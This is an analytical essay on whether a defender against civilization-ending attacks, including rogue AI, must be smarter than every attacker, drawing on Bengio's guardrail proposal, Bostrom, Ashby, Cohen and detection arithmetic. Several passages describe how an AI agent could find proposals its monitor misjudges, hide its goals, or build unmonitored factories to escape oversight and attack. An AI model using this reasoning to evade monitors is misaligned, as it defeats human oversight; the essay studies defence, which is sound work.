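# Whether a civilizational defender must out-think every potential attacker

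## The claim, and what a defender has to do

A civilizational defender is a system or institution whose job is to detect and stop attacks that could devastate civilization, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or a bid for control by a rogue AI system. Nobody has built one, though public-health agencies, intelligence services and computer-security teams each do part of the work. Some researchers expect AI to take over much of this work, because AI may also make the attacks easier. The superiority claim is that a defender must be more capable and more broadly informed than every potential attacker, because a smarter attacker could do something the defender failed to imagine. Capability here means skill at planning, inventing and acting. Others think a defender could manage with less if it had good sensors, a narrow job or a bigger budget.

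Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have disagreed about whether a defending AI must be as smart as the AI it guards against. Bengio leads LawZero, a nonprofit launched in June 2025 to research AI that is safe by design (LawZero, 2025). It plans to build a guardrail, an AI system that checks what another AI system is about to do. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025) quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. In a 2019 Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued that a second machine built solely to neutralize a hostile superintelligent one would win every time, because specialized machines beat general ones. The two have debated AI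 risk many times since, as Bengio recounts in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

Bengio's sentence is weaker than the superiority claim, because it requires only that the defender be at least as capable as the attacker it watches. That attacker is a single AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio reduces the guardrail's work to judging whether each action the agent proposes is likely to cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold, according to the Irish Examiner's *Computer scientist to develop 'honest' AI that will spot rogue systems*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the design at length, leaves open whether such a filter could guarantee absolute safety, especially against an agent that hides its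 goals.

Bengio explained why he wanted parity in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast. All neural networks make errors, and an agent much smarter than its guardrail could search for proposals that the guardrail misjudges, much as people now find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. As a partial remedy, he said, the guardrail can estimate how far to trust its own answer and reject any proposal it cannot assess reliably. This loosens the parity requirement a little, since a weaker guardrail could refuse whatever it does not understand, though it would also refuse a good deal of useful work.

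A guardrail can stop any of an agent's actions by withholding approval, because the agent has to submit every action to it first. A defender of civilization lacks this advantage, since people plotting in a rented laboratory don't submit their actions to anyone for approval.

### Four versions of the claim

Bengio had earlier asked for more than parity in the defence of humanity as a whole. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) wanted defensive AIs to "surpass the intelligence of rogue AIs". He proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies that would keep their discoveries confidential, reasoning that the makers of a rogue AI would probably be working from published research. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a question-and-answer page, sets a related condition that the defensive AI must keep a "strong strategic advantage" over any unaligned AI, meaning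 one with goals its makers did not intend. This condition is looser than it sounds, because a strategic advantage might come from greater intelligence, more hardware or a head start.

A milder requirement is that the defender be as intelligent as the attacker. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, expected a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" to help against a rogue one, though he would not rely on them alone. But equal intelligence does not determine who wins. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, matches hostile AI capable of a takeover with defensive AI of the same level and examines which side the technology favours. This is usually called the offense-defense balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker.

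LeCun holds that a defensive machine needs to be superior in only one domain, beating the hostile machine, and may be useless at everything else.

The least demanding version, adequacy at a lower level, allows a defender to be less capable than the attacker across the board as long as it does its own task well enough. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes systems that fit this version. Their specific mission is to detect misuse, flag anomalies and act fast enough to limit the harm. Banks already run detectors that flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds. These detectors could not plan a fraud, but they only need to recognise a departure from the customer's usual pattern.

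Being superior to every attacker in everything is far harder than keeping up with one known agent, because capability has many dimensions. One attacker may excel at biology and another at breaking into computers, and each needs only the one strength. The defender would have to beat the strongest attacker in each field, in effect facing a composite opponent who does not exist. If capability were a single quantity, superiority and parity would hardly differ at the scale of the whole world, since a defender at least as capable as every attacker would already equal the best of them.

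### What capability leaves out

Resources, legal authority and information also decide contests, and the argument fails when "smarter" is used to mean all of them. LeCun predicted that the defensive machine would win "if given similar amounts of computing resources". Bengio made his remark about the guardrail while appealing for money to train it at the scale of the leading models. They disagree about what a defender could achieve with roughly equal computing power.

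Authority also limits a defender. LeCun compared defensive AI systems to police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. Such a defender might shut down a hostile program, but it could not search a laboratory, however clever it was. Better information can make up for a lack of skill, and a lack of information can cancel an advantage in skill. Bengio's plan for confidential research would hide defences from the rogue AIs that have to get past them, which helps the defender without making it more intelligent.

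LeCun and Bengio both mention viruses, which kill people despite having no intelligence. LeCun argued from this that something simple could defeat even a superintelligent machine, and Bengio, in the FAQ, that a threat need not be intelligent to be catastrophic. Both are right, so we can infer little about the outcome from a gap in intelligence until we know what each side has to accomplish.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

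Much of the case that a defender must know about everything, not only AI, comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

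The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited means of preventing crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve its collective problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

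Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because physics students would eventually work out the method, and a ban on the materials would fail because they are everywhere. The threat of punishment would not deter the apocalyptic residual, which Bostrom thinks may include more than one person in a million, or over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving this group would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers a given black ball would require.

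In this story nobody outwits the defender. The United States government has Einstein and Szilard on its side, and the attackers include any inventive science student. Civilization falls because the weapon is cheap and many people are willing to use it. "Easy nukes" is therefore a poor argument that superior intelligence alone protects a defender, since the defender has it and still loses.

Bostrom's hypothesis also covers dangers that no defender of this sort could remove. Some black balls would tempt states to strike first, and he thinks the remedy for those is effective global governance. Others would cause damage by accident or through small harmful acts by a great many people.

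The defender needs broad knowledge because of what Bostrom's urn contains. He uses "technology" in its widest sense, to include scientific ideas, ways of organising people, and even ideologies. A black ball could come from any of these, and nobody can see its colour until someone has drawn it. A defender that understood only viruses would miss a discovery in physics. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, extends the worry to inventions by advanced AI, saying that people would have to be "at least as smart as the AI" to predict them.

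Bostrom weakens the argument in two ways. He concedes that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, so that some fields look dangerous in advance, as synthetic biology already does. He also allows that targeted measures can give partial protection against particular black balls, for example by limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. A defender needs broad measures only if it has to be ready for anything.

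Even then, a defender can watch every field without being the best mind in each. Bostrom's own general remedy, surveillance of the whole population, relies on information about what people do instead of on skill. He remarks that authorities who could observe everything people type would not need to crack their ciphers. He acknowledges that such surveillance would harm liberty but does not try to weigh that harm.

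### The defender's tasks

Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario can serve as a running case. Five semi-skilled people work for a year on a biological agent that would kill billions if released once. If they also have an AI system that answers their questions and helps them plan, a possibility that Bengio raised in 2023, the attacker's capability is that of the people and the AI together. The defender can have any model that the attackers can buy on the open market, and probably a better one, but it cannot match a system well ahead of all others.

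The defender has to predict that such an attack is possible, notice the preparations, judge what they are for, stop them, and stay able to do all this again. These are different tasks, and a defender might need to outclass the group at one and get by with much less ability at another.

Prediction is the defender's task that most resembles a direct contest of intelligence, because the defender must think of every attack that the five people and their AI system might think of. Greater skill helps but doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, even when there is no adversary. Bostrom recounts that American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take two, for the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb yielded 15 because an isotope of lithium that they had assumed would not contribute to the reaction did contribute. A defender can sometimes succeed without predicting the attack.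 Bengio lists pathogen detection among the defensive uses of AI, and a detection system can pick up an unfamiliar pathogen even if nobody foresaw the plot, though it may do so too late if the group has already released the pathogen.

Noticing the group depends on signatures, which are traces that an attack cannot easily avoid leaving, such as a purchase or a building's use of power. The five need equipment, supplies and somewhere to work, and in Bostrom's scenario they need them for a year. Reading a record of purchases does not take great intelligence, but somebody must hold the record. A brilliant group that has to order a scarce ingredient may be easier to find than a mediocre one that needs only household goods.

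The defender must then judge whether the activity it has found is dangerous, because the same orders and experiments could belong to vaccine research. For Bostrom, the feasibility of prevention depends partly on whether dangerous preparations differ visibly from conduct that nobody wants to forbid. Bengio's guardrail makes this kind of judgment, and his reason for parity applies most strongly here, since a capable AI system could help the five make their project look harmless. The defender can also fail by suspecting too much, and its alarms are worthless if it treats every vaccine laboratory as a plot.

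Stopping the group takes time, people and legal permission. Police officers who don't understand the biology can still seal the laboratory if the law lets them in and they arrive before the release. Bostrom warns that, in the worst case, a dangerous discovery could be used within hours or days of its publication, too soon to begin building a system of prevention. Some writers on AI safety doubt that stopping attackers one by one can ever be enough, and look instead to a pivotal act, a single large action that would prevent others from building dangerous AI.

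The last task has no fixed end, because a vulnerability lasts until protection becomes affordable, which may never happen. In the running case, the defender fails if it misses one group. Attackers can study the defender, bribe its staff, tamper with its software or acquire a better AI system. In the FAQ, Bengio worries most about an improved algorithm that, once scaled up, makes one AI system far more capable than all the rest. Matching last year's attackers would not help against such a system. His 2023 essay proposes several laboratories that share their progress, so that a rogue system from one of them would face "several good AIs of at least equal capability". He also wants several laboratories because a single defender far ahead of everyone else would be dangerous if its operators abused it or lost control of it.

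## Predicting a more capable attacker

The superiority claim rests mainly on the idea that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter opponent will do. The idea is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling Vinge that he couldn't write it and that nobody else could either. Vinge concluded that writers face this difficulty whenever they imagine minds greater than their own. His account appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

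The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* argues that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot reliably predict its moves.

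The principle doesn't hold where perfect play is possible. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategies can hold any opponent to a draw. The principle also depends on time. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry points out that someone with enough paper and patience could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and arrive at the same move. Similarly, if the five people building a biological weapon with an AI system's help rent a system that the defender can rent too, the defender can ask it the same questions and study the answers. The defender still won't know which answer the five will follow, and it can't do any of this if it lacks access to the system they use.

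### Options the defender never listed

A defender might not need to predict the attacker's exact moves if it had a complete list of the possible ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that such a list is possible. His *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board.

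In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't. In an Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines showing eleventh-century people a sketch of an air conditioner. They understand the problem of cooling a house, and might suggest running river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* adds that even someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint wouldn't expect it to work without first learning how pressure relates to temperature. A defender in this position could seize the five people's complete plans and judge them harmless because it didn't know the biology that made them dangerous.

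How often this happens depends on what Yudkowsky calls the richness of a domain. According to Alignment Forum's *Rich domain*, a domain is rich, relative to us, to the extent that both its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and its known rules do not let us easily rule out particular events. Formal noughts and crosses is among the least rich domains, while the human brain, the internet and the real world are among the richest. Chess becomes rich when people play it in a room. A list on GreaterWrong of ways to win a real game includes annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces while nobody is looking.

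A supporter of the superiority claim can now argue that an attacker needs only one option that works, and the defender must have prepared for that option. The real world offers more options than any defender can list, and a smarter attacker will search further, including where the defender knows too little to recognise an attack. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability. On this argument, a defender could expect to anticipate its attackers only if it searched at least as well as they did in every field that any of them might choose.

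This argument is good but proves less than it seems to. Yudkowsky notes that an agent less competent than we are can still be unpredictable if it searches a part of the domain that we find hard to handle. In a case cited on the Alignment Forum page, engineers used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and error, to make a clock circuit. It produced a design whose transistors worked as a radio. The algorithm surprised the engineers even though it had no general intelligence. A defender superior to every attacker could be surprised in the same way, and probably would be if many attackers were searching in different places.

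Greater intelligence does not make everything possible either. LessWrong's entry notes that we know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. It also draws weak evidence from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations. Faster-than-light travel would make the lack of signs harder to explain, so it is probably impossible. But people in the tenth century had no idea what they were missing, and we may not either. This objection is weaker in chemistry, where chemists have tested the rules exhaustively, than in human psychology, which is complicated and which people keep finding surprising ways to exploit. A defender should therefore trust its list least for attacks that work by deceiving or recruiting people.

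Yudkowsky's position is milder than his examples suggest. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* proposes a probability of at least one in three that a superintelligence with any but the most restricted options is uncontainable. A risk of that size would justify considerable caution, but people might still be able to foresee everything such a system could do.

### Counting the defender's responses

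Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, supplies another argument for a highly capable defender. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a game between a source of disturbances (here, the attacker) and a regulator that tries to keep the outcome acceptable (the defender). The attacker first chooses a row of a table. The defender sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so no single response leads to the same outcome for two different attacks.

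Under that assumption, D disturbances met by R responses leave at least D/R different outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It holds because an outcome can appear only once in each of the R columns, so the defender can produce it in at most R of the D rows. Covering all D rows therefore takes at least D/R outcomes.

The table below has four attacks and two responses, and neither column repeats an outcome.

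| Attack | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no harm | loss A |
| 2 | loss B | no harm |
| 3 | loss A | loss C |
| 4 | loss C | loss B |

With four attacks and two responses, X and Y, the law requires at least 4/2 = 2 outcomes. The defender can prevent harm by meeting attack 1 with X and attack 2 with Y, but attacks 3 and 4 do damage whichever response it chooses. If it meets attack 3 with Y and attack 4 with X, both end in loss C, so the only two outcomes are no harm and loss C. To block all four attacks, the defender would need at least four responses.

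Ashby prefers to measure variety in logarithms, which turns division into subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is then at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. Four attacks have 2 bits of variety and two responses have 1 bit, which leaves at least 1 bit, or two outcomes. Ashby summed up the law by saying that only variety can destroy variety. If a smarter attacker keeps inventing new attacks, the defender apparently has to keep inventing new responses.

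But the conclusion depends on the assumption about repeated outcomes, which often fails for real defences. Suppose all four attacks reach a company's computers over the internet, and the defender gains a third response, Z, which disconnects the network. Z produces "no harm" in every row. It would also stop a fifth attack that nobody had thought of, provided that attack had to come over the network. Cutting a computer's power would also stop many attacks on it. In the running case, police who seal the laboratory stop the work whichever pathogen the five people chose.

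Ashby at first left out such tables because they make the defender's game too easy to be interesting, but he later extended the law to cover them. If every outcome appears k times in each column, the minimum number of outcomes falls from D/R to D/(kR). With Z as the only response, k is four and the minimum is one. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, makes a similar allowance for buffering, which is passive protection that absorbs disturbances before anyone has to respond. A defender with a better buffer needs fewer responses.

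Ashby illustrates the two kinds of protection with a tortoise and a fencer. The tortoise doesn't need to tell bites from blows, because its shell blocks almost all the harm from either. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely and answer each thrust with the right parry. The claim that a defender must out-think every attacker fits the fencer much better than the tortoise.

The law is therefore about a defender's responses rather than its intelligence. Ashby insisted that it concerns possible arrangements in a rectangular table and does not depend on the properties of any machine. A very simple device with one broad response may meet a requirement that a brilliant defender with a thousand narrow remedies does not.

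Broad responses have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Disconnecting the network also stops the company's business, which may be what the attacker wanted, and it doesn't stop an employee from copying files onto a memory stick. A smart attacker will look for attacks that the broad response misses or that exploit it, so the defender's ability to imagine attacks matters again.

Ashby's game also favors the defender by letting it see the attacker's move before choosing its own. A real defender may not know which attack is under way. If it doesn't, it cannot pick the matching column, and must either choose at random or commit to one response and hope it works in many rows. Ashby also proved that a regulator's control is limited by its capacity to receive and pass on information. A defender that learns nothing about the attack cannot tailor its response, however intelligent it is.

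### What a weaker player can still predict

Vinge's Principle is about exact moves, and we can often predict other things about a stronger player. As a chess program improves, we become more sure that it will win, even though we are less sure of its next move. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to steer the game towards positions it rated highly. According to Arbital, we can therefore know a good deal about agents smarter than ourselves.

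This reply is less comforting than it sounds, because what we can predict about a stronger chess player is that we will lose. It helps a defender more to predict a step the attacker has to take in order to win. In the Arbital entry's example, we find a giant alien machine and might recognise its metal pipes and superconducting cables as efficient solutions to engineering problems. We might then conclude that intelligent beings had built it, even if we didn't know what it was for. The same idea underlies instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means. Because of this tendency, we may be surer of an agent's intermediate steps than of its final aim.

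Any attacker in the physical world likewise needs energy, materials, computers or helpers. The five people need laboratory equipment and somewhere to put it, however ingenious the method their AI system suggests. A clever plan may reduce these needs, or spread the purchases over so many suppliers that no single order looks odd. But it cannot eliminate the needs, so the defender can predict them without being able to invent the plan.

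Predicting what an attacker needs is more useful when those needs are unusual. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, the defender knows exactly what every attacker needs, but the knowledge is useless because the ingredients are as common as glass, metal and a battery. If an attack needs something rarer, the defender can look for signs of it or restrict access to it. An attacker that knows this will prefer plans with ordinary ingredients, if any exist.

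A defender can also learn from being surprised. The Arbital entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. You assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. An unexpected move is good news if it comes from RandomBlue, because you gave it a low probability for a reason, but bad news if it comes from Deep Blue, because the move probably exploits something you missed.

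By the same reasoning, an odd order of laboratory supplies may be only a mistake if it comes from an incompetent group, but it deserves attention if the group has an excellent AI adviser, even if nobody at the defending agency can say what the supplies are for. The defender therefore needs some idea of how capable a suspect is, which is much easier to learn than the suspect's plan.

### Assets that nobody can monitor

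Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, objects that reasoning of this kind assumes a finite playing field that somebody can watch. If he were a superintelligence, or controlled one, he might start by building factories underground or in space, where his rivals could not monitor them. The factories would build more factories, so production would grow exponentially. He would use it to make the AI more intelligent and to develop new weapons, and he might attack as soon as one worked.

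Herd thinks such an attacker, unlike human conspirators, would not need collaborators, who might talk, or have to build up its forces slowly. The threat of punishment would not deter it either, if retaliation could not destroy it or its backups. He finds the outcome frighteningly likely, though not inevitable, if many people come to control AI systems that can improve themselves.

Even if the objection holds, the attacker still needs energy and materials. A factory under a mountain uses energy and gives off heat. Before the factories can reproduce themselves, the attacker has to get robots and raw materials from the ordinary economy, and then dig a tunnel or launch a rocket. A defender could catch the attacker at this stage by monitoring these fairly ordinary activities. Later, the defender would still know that the attacker must be using energy somewhere, but could do little with that knowledge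 without sensors that reached the site.

Herd's objection is strong against a defender that relies on watching known territory and waits too long, but it gives less support to the claim that the defender must be smarter. Herd expects that the first party to attack without restraint would probably win, in a scenario where the others may have superintelligent systems of their own. A defender could be more capable than every attacker on the day the first hidden factory opened and still lose because it found the factory too late. Superior intelligence would help the defender guess where to look and design better sensors, but the defender would also need time to build the sensors and permission to install them.

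New weapons are harder to predict. A weapon that exploited some unknown fact of biology or physics might need no unusual supplies, and might defeat every broad response the defender had prepared. Knowing the attacker's general needs would not help, and a defender at least as inventive as the attacker would have a better chance of discovering the weapon first than a less inventive one. This is the most convincing case for the claim that a defender must out-think every potential attacker. Nobody knows how likely such weapons are. Well-tested physics and chemistry rule some of them out, but our knowledge of biology is much less complete.

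Herd's scenario also requires an attacker far more capable than the five people in the rented laboratory, who cannot put a factory in orbit. Herd hopes the first governments to control such systems will prevent the scenario by agreeing on a global moratorium and using the systems to enforce it.

### Attacks that no defender can rule out

A defender that surpassed every attacker would still fail to predict some things, partly for physical reasons. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that someone who set a pinball's starting position with atomic precision could predict its path to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces, because each bounce magnifies the remaining error. Greater intelligence would not help. The same limit hampers attackers, who cannot rely on long plans that need every step to go exactly as they foresaw.

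Computer science sets another limit, on judging an attack as well as predicting it. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, perhaps in a changed form. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already shown that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is a virus.

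The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect virus detector exists. An attacker can write a program that contains the detector and runs it on the program itself. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the detector labels it "not a virus", the program infects other files, so it is one. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

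The proof holds however clever the detector is, so it applies even to the most capable AI system anyone could build, as long as that system is a program. The attacker doesn't have to be clever either, since the contradictory virus takes only a few lines, but it does need a copy of the detector. Keeping the detector secret would make the virus harder to write, but the detector would still be imperfect, because a program that fools it exists whether or not anyone can find it.

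A detector that watches what a program does, instead of reading its code, faces the same problem. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is doing its ordinary job, but it counts as a virus under his definition. To tell legitimate use from an attack, the detector would have to recognise dangerous inputs by their appearance, which Cohen had already shown to be impossible in general.

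Cohen thought detection had some use. He showed that any particular virus can be caught by some detector and that any particular detector can be evaded by some virus. One of his sample viruses marks infected files with the line 1234567, and a detector can find it by looking for that line. An attacker who knows this can change the line to 123456. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents Cohen's proof alongside a later result, that undetectable viruses exist. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) argues that computer scientists should respond to the impossibility by redefining the problem and aiming for solutions that work well in practice.

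Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this kind of reasoning to AI. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues take any program T and build a second program that runs T and then harms people, so it causes harm exactly when T finishes. A checker that could always tell whether the second program was harmful could therefore always tell whether T would finish, which is impossible. They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can write a procedure that contains such a machine in every case.

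Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof covers only the problem of checking arbitrary programs. A checker that has to be right about every possible program will sometimes fail, but it might still be right about all the programs anybody runs. Undecidability also does not mean that a particular program is beyond analysis. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that an answer may exist for programs of any fixed size, but the difficulty of finding it grows without limit as the size increases. It also grows fast; a simple machine they mention, with five internal states, takes 47,176,870 steps to stop.

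Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and the software on their phones has not caused a catastrophe such as nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that we can assume the same practical safety for a superintelligence. They have shown that no checker can guarantee zero risk, but their theorem does not establish how large the risk would be.

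A defender can avoid the theorem more directly by refusing whatever it cannot verify. Alfonseca and colleagues show only that no containment procedure can both block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A procedure that blocked everything would never let a harmful program through. A more useful one would allow only programs it could prove safe, though it would also block many harmless ones. Bengio's guardrail follows the same policy when it rejects proposals it cannot assess reliably. A fairly simple checker can do this because it doesn't need to understand the programs it rejects.

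A defender who refuses every program the checker cannot verify also loses the harmless ones among them. Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy against viruses was isolation, with no sharing of programs, and that this was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly object that engineers can verify programs of restricted kinds, such as those that schedule trains, but people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, which do not fit those restrictions.

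Refusal also works only when there is a request to refuse. A company can decline to run an unverified program, and a supplier can decline to ship DNA to an unknown customer, but the defender has to find the five people before it can refuse them anything else.

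## The odds of catching an attack

The defender's chance of finding the five people depends on how many of their steps it might notice. Its chance of preventing a catastrophe also depends on how many other groups are trying something similar. People who work in security have drawn opposite conclusions from these two facts, and simple arithmetic shows when each one holds.

### Two dilemmas

On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The Home Secretary told the House of Commons that the bombers had wanted to kill most of the Cabinet (Hansard, 1984). Thatcher survived. Later that day the IRA said in a statement, "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always" (TheJournal.ie).

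In computer security, the defender's dilemma is that an intruder needs to break into only one machine to get a foothold in a company's network, while the company has to protect every machine. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers for the RAND Corporation study *The Defender's Dilemma*. The officers felt that attackers had the advantage and would keep it.

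In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the computer-security writer Richard Bejtlich argues that intruders have a similar problem, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. Even a single compromised machine offers many signs. The chance of discovery increases if the intruder spreads to other machines, so somebody is most likely to notice the biggest incidents. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich calls it defeatist to think that some intruders are too crafty to detect, because intruders generally cannot hide perfectly, continuously and forever.

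The Brighton bomb lay in room 629 on a long timer for 24 days, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*. A single good search during that time might have found it. Police work later led to the arrest of the man who planted it, but only after the bomb had killed people.

### Steps and attempts

Suppose an attack takes n steps and the defender notices each step with probability p, independently of the others. The attackers escape only if the defender misses every step, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The defender therefore catches the attack with probability

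1 − (1 − p)^n.

This is the intruder's dilemma. Even if p is small, the probability approaches certainty as the number of steps grows.

Now suppose that N groups each make one attempt, and that each group escapes with probability q. The defender stops all of them with probability (1 − q)^N, so at least one group escapes with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

This is the defender's dilemma. The two formulas have the same form because an event that is unlikely on any one occasion is likely to happen at least once over many.

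Setting q = (1 − p)^n combines them. The table shows the results for 20 groups and an attack of 32 steps, the length of a simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test AI models.

| Chance of noticing each step | Chance of catching a given attack | Chance that at least one of 20 escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 81% | 99% |
| 10% | 97% | 50% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 1.6% |

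With p at 5 per cent, the defender misses any given step 19 times out of 20 but still catches about 81 per cent of attacks. That would be a good record for a police force, but about four of the 20 groups will escape on average, and at least one almost certainly will. If p rises to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one group escapes falls to about 1.6 per cent. Quadrupling p makes each group about 240 times less likely to escape, because the improvement applies at all 32 steps.

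For the same reason, a modest improvement in detection can offset a large increase in the number of attackers. Suppose the eight thousand people in Bostrom's estimate of the apocalyptic residual formed groups of five, and each group made one attempt. With 1,600 groups instead of 20, the chance of at least one escape at p = 20 per cent would rise from 1.6 to 72 per cent. Raising p to 30 per cent would bring the chance back below 2 per cent.

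A smarter attacker can improve its odds by finding a shorter plan. At p = 20 per cent, a group escapes 33 per cent of the time if the attack takes five steps, compared with less than 0.1 per cent if it takes 32. A smarter attacker can also lower p by making each step look more ordinary.

The defender's intelligence may affect p less than its access to information does. Bejtlich says that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, and that this is often outside its control because the team doesn't own the computers. In the running case, the defender could also raise p by flagging more orders for laboratory equipment, though this would produce more false alarms.

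Detection must also come early enough for the police to act. If that means within the first 20 of the 32 steps, the chance that at least one of 20 groups succeeds at p = 20 per cent rises from 1.6 to about 21 per cent.

Layers of defence can work well together even if each is weak. Libicki and colleagues model an attack on a company as two stages. The attacker has to break into one of the company's machines, then get from that machine to something valuable. Its chance of success is the product of its chances at the two stages. If the defences stop 70 per cent of attackers at each stage, only 9 per cent get through both.

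### Misses that go together

These figures assume that misses are independent of each other. In practice the defender may miss many steps for the same reason. Suppose each group has a 5 per cent chance of being invisible to the defender, perhaps because it buys from a supplier whose records nobody collects or because it has bribed the official who reads them. With p = 20 per cent for all other groups, the chance that at least one of 20 groups escapes is then about 65 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent. Better detection of visible groups hardly helps, because the invisible ones still escape.

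Failures shared between groups have a different effect. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender's whole system has a blind spot that hides all 20 groups at once. The chance that at least one escapes is then only about 6.5 per cent, but if one does, the rest probably do too. Groups that take advice from the same AI system might well escape or be caught together, since their plans would probably be similar.

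Whether the defender should prefer independent failures depends on how many successful attacks a catastrophe requires. In the running case, one release is enough, so the defender is better off if failures happen together and therefore on fewer occasions. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, a single bomber might destroy a city, but devastating civilization would take hundreds. The defender could then survive missing an occasional bomber, but not a blind spot that hid all of them.

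### Attackers who learn from failure

Attackers who can try again may learn which of their steps gave them away. In *The Problem with Automated Defenses* (2009), Bejtlich calls automated defences the easiest to penetrate, because an intruder can test attacks against them until one works. An intruder that runs these tests on its own copy of the defence can fail many times without the defender knowing.

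Suppose each failed group reveals one step that the defender was watching, and later groups replace it with one the defender cannot see. The first group has to get through 32 watched steps, the second 31, and the twentieth only 13. At p = 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 20 groups succeeds rises from 1.6 per cent to about 24 per cent.

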